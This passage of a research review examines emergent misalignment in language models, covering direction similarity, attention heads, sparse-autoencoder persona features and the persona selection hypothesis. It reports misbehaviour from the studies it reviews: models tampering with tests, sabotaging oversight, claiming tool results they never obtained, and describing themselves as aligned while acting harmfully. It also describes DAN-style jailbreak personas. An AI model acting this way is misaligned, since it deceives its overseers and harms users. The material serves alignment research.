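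Nadaf also tested random adapters matched to the real ones, which scored 0.16 before he removed the common component and 0.11 after. The first score is more than ten times the chance figure of 0.014, so the network apparently turns even unrelated weight changes into somewhat similar shifts. The control makes it very unlikely that the adapters' shape alone explains the real adapters' score of 0.90. However, all three real adapters were trained to give confident advice in a similar format, which could also make their shifts similar, and untrained random adapters can't test for that. Adapters trained on good advice in the same three fields would be a more demanding control, but only the medical dataset has a harmless counterpart. Nadaf says that comparable ones for finance and sports do not exist.

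He then tested whether training in one field affects another. His measure, the margin, compares the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned answer of similar length:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(\text{misaligned answer}_i) - \log p(\text{aligned answer}_i)\right].$$

Training on financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and training on medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11. The probabilities cover whole answers, so in an answer of 200 tokens a rise of 51 nats would average only about a quarter of a nat per token. Nadaf left out sports because he had too few suitable questions.

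These two figures show transfer in both directions, but they lack a baseline from harmless training. In the same study, training on a mixture of harmless datasets raised the margin by 38 nats on questions unrelated to the training data. The questions differ, so one can't simply subtract 38 from 51, but even harmless fine-tuning can evidently change this measure substantially.

### Spreading the same amount of bad data over four fields

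Nadaf also tested the selection account's prediction that spreading bad data over more fields strengthens their effect. He kept the total at 230,447 training tokens, either all from one field or divided equally among code, medicine, finance and sports.

To find out what the four parts would do without interacting during training, he trained four adapters separately, each on a quarter of the budget, and added their weights together. He also trained an adapter on four harmless datasets of the same total size. The figures below are in nats and compare each adapter with the original model.

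| Adapter | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on four bad datasets together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Sum of four adapters trained separately on bad data | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained on four harmless datasets together | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Training on the four bad datasets together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the summed adapters did (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0), and by 13.0 nats more than the harmless mixture did. Nadaf had chosen this rise as his main measure before the run, so it counts as the predicted result. On the full margin, however, joint training scored 9.2 nats lower than the summed adapters. The aligned answers had also become more probable, by a larger amount under joint training, and Nadaf could not explain why.

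The extra effect is also small, at 12.6 nats, less than a third of the 44.1 nats he had set before the run as the size that would matter. On questions outside the four fields, the judge model rated 26.9% of the four-field model's answers as misaligned, against an average of 15.4% for the single-field models, but this difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.15$). A model trained on only code and finance reached 41.0%. The harmless mixture produced 1.0%, so the content of the data clearly matters, but it is much less certain that spreading the data over more fields increases misalignment.

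### Whitening

The chance figure of 0.014 assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, but most of the variation in the residual stream from one text to the next lies along a few directions. Two difference vectors can both have large components along one of these directions for reasons unrelated to misalignment, which makes their cosine large.

Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space until activations vary equally in every direction. Take a residual stream with only two entries that vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. One dataset gives the difference vector $(10, 2)$ and another gives $(10, -0.5)$. Their raw cosine is

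$$\frac{10\cdot 10 + 2\cdot(-0.5)}{\sqrt{104}\,\sqrt{100.25}} \approx 0.97.$$

Dividing each entry by its standard deviation turns the vectors into $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. Their dot product is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the cosine falls from 0.97 to zero. The original cosine was high because of the first entry, where a difference of 10 is only one standard deviation. In the second entry, the first dataset moves the activations by two standard deviations and the other moves them half a standard deviation in the opposite direction.

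With 5,120 entries that vary together, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ takes the place of the separate standard deviations:

$$\cos_{\text{white}}(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u}\;\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}}.$$

Drake and Eberstadt computed this for four datasets on Qwen2.5-32B, whose residual stream also has 5,120 entries. They expressed all four directions in the activations of the shared base model.

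| Pair of datasets | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Insecure code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Insecure code and financial | 0.03 |

All six values exceed those for an unrelated contrast, but five are tiny. The raw cosine between the financial and sports directions was 0.57, so whitening removed nearly all of their similarity.

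Some of the directions come from few misaligned answers (the numbers range from 38 to 177), so Drake and Eberstadt checked whether noisy estimates could explain the low values. They split the answers in half and computed each direction twice, and the reliability was about 0.98. They also trained several models on insecure code with different random seeds. The directions from those runs had pairwise cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, which gives a ceiling for two datasets that lead to the same direction. The cosine between the code and medical advice directions ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, depending on the seed of the code model. The gap between 0.30 and 0.75 is much too wide for randomness in training to explain, though the ceiling comes from code alone and the directions for other datasets could vary more between seeds.

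They also compared the direction from fine-tunes of the base model with the direction from fine-tunes of the chat model, and found a raw cosine of about 0.80 and a whitened cosine of about 0.31. The whitened cosine of 0.27 between the code and medical advice directions looks less small by comparison, since moving from code to medical advice changes the whitened direction only slightly more than moving from the base model to the chat model does.

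### Why 0.90 and 0.04 can both be right

As the two-dimensional example shows, two vectors can have a cosine near one before whitening and zero after it. Nadaf removed one common component but did not whiten, so his cosine of 0.90 may include a good deal of agreement along high-variance directions. But whitening can't explain the whole difference, because the raw cosine of 0.57 between financial and sports advice is well below his range of 0.84 to 0.94.

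The two studies also compare different vectors. Nadaf's shifts contain everything the three fine-tunes changed, and learning to give short, confident advice would move all three models in the same way. Drake and Eberstadt subtract aligned from misaligned answers, which should cancel much of that shared change. But they take the answers from different models. If the financial model's misaligned answers tend to be about money and the sports model's about physical danger, some of this difference in subject will remain in the directions and make them look less similar than the underlying causes of the misbehaviour are.

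The papers also trained their models differently. Nadaf's models are all adapters on a 14-billion-parameter model. Drake and Eberstadt took the code direction from an adapter but the other three from full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning on code produced almost no misalignment at that size. They argue that mixing methods did not cause the low cosines. If the training method determined how similar the directions were, the three from full fine-tuning should resemble one another most. But the strongest overlap is between code and medical advice, which came from different methods.

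The raw cosine is a better guide to whether one model's direction will work in another, because steering and ablation act on the raw activations. The whitened cosine is more informative about whether two directions share something distinctive, but it can exaggerate differences along directions in which activations hardly vary and which may not affect later layers.

Ablation tests do not depend on this choice, and their results also differ. Drake and Eberstadt ablated directions in a 32-billion-parameter chat model that they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction in the most effective group of layers cut misaligned responses to the eight original questions from 21.4% to 9.8% of all answers, while removing a random direction left the rate at about 22%. Removing the insecure-code direction did not eliminate the misalignment, even though code and medical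 advice had the largest whitened cosine of any pair. Soligo and colleagues had removed 78% and 90% of the misalignment with a direction from another model. Their models were presumably trained on the group's own advice datasets, so a direction may transfer between kinds of advice but not from code to advice. The larger model and the full fine-tuning could also explain why the code direction failed.

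In his experiment with divided budgets, Nadaf tested three pairs of datasets as well as the set of four. Joint training on financial and sports advice raised the misaligned answers by 6.0 nats more than summing the separate adapters did, even though the two datasets look almost unrelated in the whitened geometry. Joint training had no extra effect on the two pairs that included code. The financial and sports result is slight and comes from a smaller model, but it suggests that a low whitened cosine does not prevent two datasets from reinforcing each other.

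### Shared attention heads

Two models could have similar directions but produce them with different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared parts among the attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each moving its own selection of information between tokens. Their 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers with 16 heads each.

They first checked that their directions affect behaviour. Adding the direction at layer 23 raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 17 out of 20 in the medical model, from 7 to 10 out of 20 in the financial model and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model. They then ran the original model and a fine-tuned model on the same question and copied the output of one head from the fine-tuned model into the original. If this moved the original model's activations at layer 23 toward the misalignment direction,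 the head received a high score. They did this for all 368 heads below that layer and kept the five highest-scoring heads in each fine-tuned model.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five of all three models. This overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance. All the selected heads are in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total, and if five were picked at random from those 96 for each model, an average of about 0.014 heads would be common to all three.

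In the main test, as the fine-tuned models wrote answers, they replaced the outputs of the model's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced on the same text. They repeated this with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The rates are percentages of all 144 answers, 16 for each of nine questions from their own list. An answer could count as misaligned only if it scored at least 70 for coherence.

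| Fine-tuned model | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads reduced misalignment in every model without making the answers less coherent. The result is least certain for the medical model, because the 95% interval for the advantage over replacing random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. Copying all of that model's five selected heads into the original model also produced only roughly a fifth of the full internal movement toward the medical direction, compared with about half for finance and sports.

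The replacement test used each model's own five heads, so it doesn't isolate the three that the models share. Haseeb and Tahir tested those three by swapping their outputs between models and measuring how strongly the receiving model preferred fixed misaligned answers. On a scale where the original model's heads have 0% effect and the receiving model's own heads have 100%, the swapped-in heads had between 59% and 119%. Heads from the medical model had the weakest effect, at 59% in the financial model and 83% in the sports model. Nadaf had likewise found less transfer from medical training to financial questions than the other way round.

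These results come from nine questions and one small model. The three directions were all computed from the same 50 pairs of answers, which came from the medical model, so they may look more alike than they would have with answers from each model. The three training runs also used the same random seed, so their adapters may have started with the same random values in $A$, which alone could favour the same heads.

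### A shared character or a shared starting network

The selection account predicts that models trained separately on bad medical advice and bad financial advice should change in similar ways, because both datasets strengthen one malicious character. The by-product account can predict the same thing. All the models in each comparison start from closely related weights, and similar examples passing through similar weights give similar gradients. The three advice datasets share a format and a kind of harm, and language models wrote all of them. Agreement among advice models is therefore weak evidence for a shared character.

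Insecure code makes a better test, since it has little in common with advice on the surface. Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions for insecure code and medical advice overlap more than those for financial and sports advice, which is hard to explain by similar data alone. But the overlap is still small, and the code direction did not suppress the medical model's misalignment. They conclude that the models only partly share a subspace, and that training on each dataset produces a largely distinct direction within it.

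Someone who favours selection could accept this and say the datasets select different characters, perhaps a careless programmer and a reckless doctor, with some traits in common. The shared part could equally be a simpler feature not tied to any character, such as a representation of text that would harm its reader. A cosine can't distinguish these possibilities. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on good medical advice. When they replaced the five medical heads in that model, its preference for misaligned answers barely changed, from $-0.151$ to $-0.147$, so these heads do not favour such answers after every kind of medical training. However, they swapped heads only among the three misaligned models. Putting the good-advice model's shared heads into a misaligned model would show how much of the effect comes from harmful training and how much from learning to give advice.

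Comparing models with separate pretraining would be the best way to test whether the misalignment direction depends on the starting network. Llama and Gemma models can also become misaligned after narrow training, so the behaviour does not depend on Qwen's particular weights. Cosine similarity cannot compare directions between these families, because the coordinates of their residual streams do not correspond and often differ in number. The comparison would need a learned mapping between the two spaces, or a test of whether the same training examples push both models toward the same kinds of answers. Drake and Eberstadt transferred a direction from one model to another, but both models came from the same pretraining.

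## Whether the directions represent characters learned in pretraining

Researchers can investigate what a misalignment direction represents by searching for text that activates it, ideally text like the model's pretraining data. Comparing directions only shows how similar they are. Wang and colleagues ran such a search at OpenAI in June 2025, and Vetter and colleagues followed with four open models in August 2026. Neither study used rank-one adapters (the four open models had rank-32 adapters on all their attention and MLP matrices), so the results apply to rank-one adapters only if those work through the same internal features.

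### Sparse autoencoders

Both groups used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into directions from a long fixed list. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx c + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i(x)$ is the feature's activity and $c$ is a constant vector. Training makes the approximation as accurate as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features, and only 64 could be active at any token, or about one in 33,000.

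This restriction tends to give each feature a recognisable subject, which researchers identify by reading the passages where it is most active. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how such labelling can fail, gives the example of a mathematics feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra".

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form in pretraining. They then applied the unchanged autoencoder to the chat model before and after fine-tuning.

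Any feature they found therefore existed in the base model, as the selection account requires, but the method could hardly have given a different result. If fine-tuning had created a new direction, the autoencoder would have represented it as a mixture of existing features or left it in the approximation error. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison can only find existing features that grow stronger or weaker. Testing whether any of these features can cause broad misalignment is more informative.

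### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on their 44 test questions and averaged each feature's activity over the tokens. They subtracted the original model's average from each fine-tuned model's to get the feature's increase. They then averaged the increases over nine fine-tuned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and numbered the features by rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

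A feature can become more active without affecting behaviour, so the researchers used steering to test the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector, and kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment. They tried each of these at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and measured misalignment at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the highest misalignment scores.

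Feature #10, the "toxic persona" feature, had the largest effect. Six of the others relate to sarcasm or mockery, including sarcastic bad advice, understatement and scathing reviews. The remaining three have labels that barely suggest harm: conflict in fiction, miscellaneous fiction and first-person narrative.

### The toxic persona feature

On pretraining text, feature #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable speakers. OpenAI's examples are a German fighter pilot in 1941 laughing about firing on a crowd, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction who plans to trap Harry into marriage, and a man who boasts about his system for seducing women. In real chat conversations, the feature is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Its direction also aligns with output tokens such as "killing", "attackers"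 and "executions".

Many jailbreaks are instructions to play a character who ignores the rules, such as "Do Anything Now", or DAN. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and used o3-mini to identify the prompts that describe a rule-breaking persona in detail. The feature's peak activity separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a random persona jailbreak scores higher than a random prompt from the other group, so chance is 0.5. The comparison with other jailbreaks is more informative because both groups of prompts are attempts to get forbidden answers.

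However, a prompt that describes a persona in detail is probably longer than one that doesn't, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain a token that strongly activates the feature. Comparing prompts of equal length would show how much length affects the result. The test also had no group of prompts describing harmless characters in similar detail, so it can't show whether the feature responds to a character or to rule-breaking language.

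Steering GPT-4o toward feature #10 made it answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the fine-tuned models away from the feature nearly eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model and reduced it less in the model trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI describes steering with a single vector as a "blunt instrument", since answers at the steering strengths used can be incoherent or end abruptly.

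Among the models trained on synthetic code or advice, the increase in the feature's activity also separated misaligned models from aligned ones perfectly, and a single question was often enough to classify a model well. This test was not fully independent, because the researchers had ranked the features by their increase in nine of the same models. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misalignment did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature may therefore have to reach a certain strength before it changes the answers, as the steering vectors in earlier experiments did.

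To find out why training would strengthen this feature, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o toward it and measured how well the model predicted the training replies. Steering made the replies more probable in every set of wrong advice and less probable in almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the feature would therefore reduce the training error on wrong advice even if nothing else in the model changed. This result fits the selection account well, but it also fits the by-product account.

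### Reinforcement learning and personas in chains of thought

When a model is fine-tuned on written examples, broad misalignment has another possible explanation. A language model instructed to be wrong wrote the bad answers, and their wording may have conveyed more of a malicious character than the errors alone. The fine-tuned model would then be copying that character instead of inferring it from the errors.

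Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance. The models became more misaligned as training went on, but also less coherent. The researchers therefore evaluated the latest version of each model for which less than 5% of answers were incoherent, and less than 15% under a looser definition of incoherence.

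They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so it is unlikely to teach a detailed new character. But many scores accumulate over a training run, and each one strengthens or weakens an answer the model can already produce. The result supports the view that training draws on something already in the model, though this could be a general tendency toward harmful answers rather than a character.

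Rewarding misconduct does not always have this effect. Another version of o3-mini learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks by tampering with the tests, but still scored 0% on the 44 questions. However, it more often sabotaged oversight and claimed results from tools it could not use.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the task is graded, led to emergent misalignment. The misalignment disappeared when they used documents resembling pretraining text to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. This supports selection more strongly than the o3-mini result does, because changing what reward hacking implied about a character changed how far the misbehaviour spread.

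Reasoning models also write out a chain of thought before they answer. The original o3-mini's chain of thought often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The chains of thought of models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes included another character, such as a "bad boy persona", an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" or DAN. Wang and colleagues used o3-mini as a judge and found that such personas appeared on substantially more questions in these models than in models rewarded for correct advice.

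This is the most literal evidence that a model is playing a character, but it has other possible explanations. A model rewarded for wrong answers may mention a persona to justify them, without the persona causing them. It would help to know whether the model's answers are misaligned more often when it names a persona first. The names are also weak evidence about pretraining in particular, since a model could have learned about DAN and AntiGPT from jailbreak examples in post-training.

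### Persona features in four open models

Vetter and colleagues used existing autoencoders for the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and trained a matching model on good advice in the same field. Wang and colleagues had ranked features by comparing each fine-tuned model with the original. Comparing the harmful-advice model with the good-advice model is better, because changes that come from learning to give any advice in that field largely cancel.

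The harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakened features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity. But most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection with alignment, and many of these concerned the structure of prompts or conversations.

The researchers chose about 30 features per model for steering, mostly by reading automatically generated labels. The rates below are percentages of all answers to the eight original questions. At most 10% of a steered model's answers could be incoherent. The fine-tuned models had no such limit, and for Llama and Qwen the highest rate comes from a fine-tuned model with about 18% incoherent answers.

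| Model | Features tested | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.08% | 35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | about 35% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.58% | 27.08% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.25% | 26.67% |

The 62% comes from a Gemma 3 feature labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", which is active on attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil version of itself. Under steering, the model's answers described it as a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, though they sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. In Gemma 2, three features each produced rates above 30%, but the answers they produced to the same question had little in common. One feature produced a wish to be worshipped by the whole world, another produced moralising about gender, and the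 third produced speeches calling for collective action.

As a control, the group steered each model with 50 features picked at random from the same 200 that had increased the most. On Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random features averaged at most 0.2% misaligned answers at their best coherent setting, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The group gives no averages for Gemma 3, which had the strongest feature. The labels clearly helped find features that cause misalignment, but about four in five of the chosen features did not cause it.

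A feature that causes misalignment in a normal model is not always the best one to steer away from when correcting a misaligned model. Steering away from Gemma 3's "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" feature cut the misalignment rate from 35.00% to 5.42% in the medical model, but only from 25.42% to 16.25% in the legal one. Steering away from a feature for science fiction about AI and space colonies cut the rates further, to 4.17% and 8.75%, even though that feature had induced a rate of only 4.38% in the normal model. If the fine-tuned models were misaligned mainly because they were playing the jailbreak character, steering away from the jailbreak feature should have worked best.

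In Llama, strengthening a weakened feature for the assistant's claims about its role also reduced the medical model's misalignment rate, from 22.92% to 1.67%. The selection account can explain this as one character replacing another, but the erosion account also predicts it, because the assistant's identity is part of what post-training added.

### Training on villains' stories

To find out where 23 misalignment-inducing features might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for the text that most activated them. The documents came from an open pretraining corpus and covered 24 topics equally. For some features, the top documents contained dark fictional characters, domination, coercive control or first-person accounts of abuse. For others, they shared a tone, such as irony or mockery, but had very little subject matter in common. Many were political blog posts,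 opinion pieces or descriptions of characters on fan sites.

These documents show what kind of text activates the features, but the models may have learned the features from other text. The pretraining data of all four models is secret, so the researchers can't tell whether it included any of these documents. A direct test of the features' origin would require adding or removing such stories during pretraining and checking whether the features form.

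They could, however, test whether villains' stories are enough to make a finished model misaligned. They first trained each model on the 1,000 raw documents that most activated one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models often wrote text resembling web pages instead of answering the question. For three features, they then turned selected documents into replies. They generated a suitable question for each document and cleaned up the text, but kept its content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58% of all answers, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32.08% of the time. Training on human-written text alone did not reliably produce coherent misalignment.

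GPT-4o-mini used the documents as inspiration for new questions and answers on the same themes. Training on 1,000 of these pairs did produce misalignment, at rates of up to 10.42% in Gemma 3, with incoherence below 10%. Pairs based on one Gemma model's feature also produced misalignment in the other. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers point to that character more efficiently than a story does. On this view, a story about a villain can strengthen the model's representation of villains without implying that the assistant is one.

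Synthetic pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect. In Gemma 3, they led to 3.96% misaligned answers, compared with 10.42% for pairs based on the chosen documents at the same training settings. Across the four comparisons, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high for the chosen documents (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5), though the interval treats answers from the same model to the same question as independent. The chosen documents had also passed a filter that favoured harmful content, which the random ones apparently had not, so the difference could come from harmful content in general rather than the villain feature. Equally harmful documents that don't activate the feature would be a better control.

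Wang and colleagues also tried human-written data, including vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong answers to maths questions. GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers after a few steps of training, but harmless human data had a similar effect. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% under the usual limits on incoherence, and feature #10 hardly became more active. Wang and colleagues conclude that the misaligned answers probably come from a different effect, in which a slightly broken model occasionally writes something offensive. The feature therefore does not track every answer that a judge scores as misaligned.

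### A character, a tone or harmful content

Feature #10 is active when a villain is speaking, and strengthening it makes the model talk like one. This doesn't establish that the feature represents a character, because it could equally represent cruel speech or contempt for other people, which villains in fiction express more often than most speakers. Some of the passages that activate it most contain no villain, including a mocking history of Texas and a news report about awards for sexist remarks. On chat data, it is also highly active when a user asks for an offensive joke.

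A feature's label can misdescribe what happens when the feature is strengthened. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that was most active when the model disclaimed having feelings or opinions as an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. At a high enough steering strength, the disclaimers disappeared completely, although strengthening the feature should have preserved them if the label described its effect. At half that strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

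This objection applies less to feature #10, because its label matches its effect under steering and misalignment rises steadily as steering gets stronger. The labels of the other features, such as "first-person narrative" and "miscellaneous fiction", are less convincing because they do not explain why strengthening these features makes GPT-4o malicious.

The number of features involved also makes it less likely that a single villainous character explains the bad behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' tests, feature #10 made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, while the feature for sarcasm and satire did make it state more falsehoods. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in the feature for understatement. The model trained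 on insecure code was more likely to talk about control or violate privacy. No fine-tuned model's mixture of bad behaviours matched the effect of any one feature.

However, several features could represent one character. *DECODE* describes feature splitting, in which an autoencoder spreads a single concept over several features. One villain could appear in the list as separate features for threats, mockery and boasting. The ten features' directions are more similar to one another than those of random features, which is consistent with splitting, but sarcastic text could produce the same similarity without any common character. Someone who favours selection can also explain each model's behaviour as a different mixture of characters. Testing that explanation would require predicting the behaviour from the mixture before measuring it.

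Other accounts explain emergent misalignment without a character. Nadaf cites a proposal by Wyse and colleagues that it is a combination of increased instruction-following and perceived hostile intent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts which responses become harmful. Prompting a model to play an evil persona produced a different pattern, which is evidence against a general switch to such a persona.

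If training selects a character, one might also expect the model's description of itself to match its behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that received at least one harmful answer. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

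The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions and chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. The security, legal and insecure-code models gave harmful answers to 97%, 92% and 65% of the questions, but chose the aligned description every time. When the models had to pick their own answer from a pair, the financial model correctly picked 99% of its very harmful answers, while the insecure-code model picked only 14%.

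The medical model readily chose the misaligned description, although bad medical advice presumably hides its harm just as insecure code without a warning does. This makes it harder to argue that the insecure-code model claims to be aligned because training selected a deceitful character. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, Weckauff and colleagues found nearly orthogonal directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment in every model. So even when a model behaves harmfully and describes itself as misaligned, training may have changed two separate traits rather than selected a single character.

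## The persona selection model of February 2026 and the argument from adapter size

The insecure-code model of Weckauff and colleagues gave harmful answers but described itself as aligned, which doesn't fit a simple switch from one consistent character to another. Whether this also counts against persona selection depends on exactly what the hypothesis is. Its fullest statement is the post that Marks and colleagues, three researchers at Anthropic, published on 23 February 2026.

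### What the hypothesis claims

To predict text well, a network needs some representation of the people in it. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation has to reflect what each character wants and knows. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems of science fiction. In a chat, the network writes the lines of one more character, which they call the Assistant.

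Their formal version has four parts:

1. Pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over personas. This includes various hypotheses about the Assistant, for example that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Each post-training example, an input with a reply, acts as evidence. Hypotheses that predicted the reply gain weight, and hypotheses that predicted the opposite lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the earlier text of a conversation still affect which version of the Assistant appears.
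4. The traits of the Assistant largely determine how the finished system behaves.

Anthropic's short summary of the post adds that post-training makes these refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas".

Emergent misalignment follows from the second part. Someone who inserts vulnerabilities into code without being asked is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, to enjoy sabotaging users, or to be generally sarcastic. Training on such code raises the weight of these last three hypotheses, and each of them affects answers on other topics. The same reasoning applies to a stranger result that Marks and colleagues cite from a second paper by Betley's group. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states.

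The authors also accept that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax Anthropic uses to let a model call software tools, which no character in the pretraining data could know. They add that the Assistant need not be a single coherent character across contexts, and that the network may drop out of character or simulate the character badly. These allowances are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute. For example, it can explain Weckauff's mismatch between behaviour and self-description as either a distribution over several Assistants or a poor simulation of one. The authors themselves ask for more precise versions that define a persona and specify which kinds of learning the hypothesis rules out.

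The post does not present the idea as original. It cites Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, both from 2022, for the notion that a text predictor contains models of the agents in the text. It also lists as forerunners Hubinger, Shanahan and their colleagues in 2023, Byrnes in 2024 and the blogger nostalgebraist in 2025. The post mainly adds a name, a collection of evidence and a few new experiments.

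Some of that evidence concerns ordinary assistants. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and others, who found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. The same direction exists in the base models, before any post-training. The persona selection model predicts this kind of result, but Marks and colleagues warn that interpretability methods may find reused representations more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their model.

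### Whether the Assistant accounts for all of the behaviour

Even if post-training selects a character, that character may not explain everything the system does. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. A popular drawing depicts this view as a tentacled monster (a "shoggoth") behind a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the simulated character.

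An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies.

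The example matters for emergent misalignment because a judge model is given only the fine-tuned model's answers. Malicious answers might come from a malicious Assistant, or from a crude rule that brings in different unpleasant characters for different questions. The second possibility would fit the mixture of features that Wang and colleagues found at OpenAI, in which no single feature reproduced a fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

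The post's experiments rule out only the extremes. Post-trained models mostly write like base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as though it were metadata in a programming notebook. This behavior gives no sign of a hidden agent with steady goals. But the Assistant's preferences sometimes show up where the Assistant isn't speaking. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between an easy probability question and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with the outcome that leads to the probability question 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

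Predicting text about an Assistant with certain traits would not by itself lead a network to bias a coin. Marks and colleagues therefore think it is too strong to equate fine-tuning with conditioning, in which new evidence changes the probabilities of a fixed set of hypotheses. They also cite studies that found a small share of features, under 1% in one case, only in post-trained models. Many of these features relate to refusal or the chat format.

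A further doubt is about scale. A commenter under the post pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining. In that scenario, early training gives the model a fixed identity as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, and later training on long tasks distorts this identity without replacing it. The meaning of "honest" loosens until convenient falsehoods no longer count as lies, and the model gradually comes to treat useful means, such as gathering information and resources, as goals in themselves.

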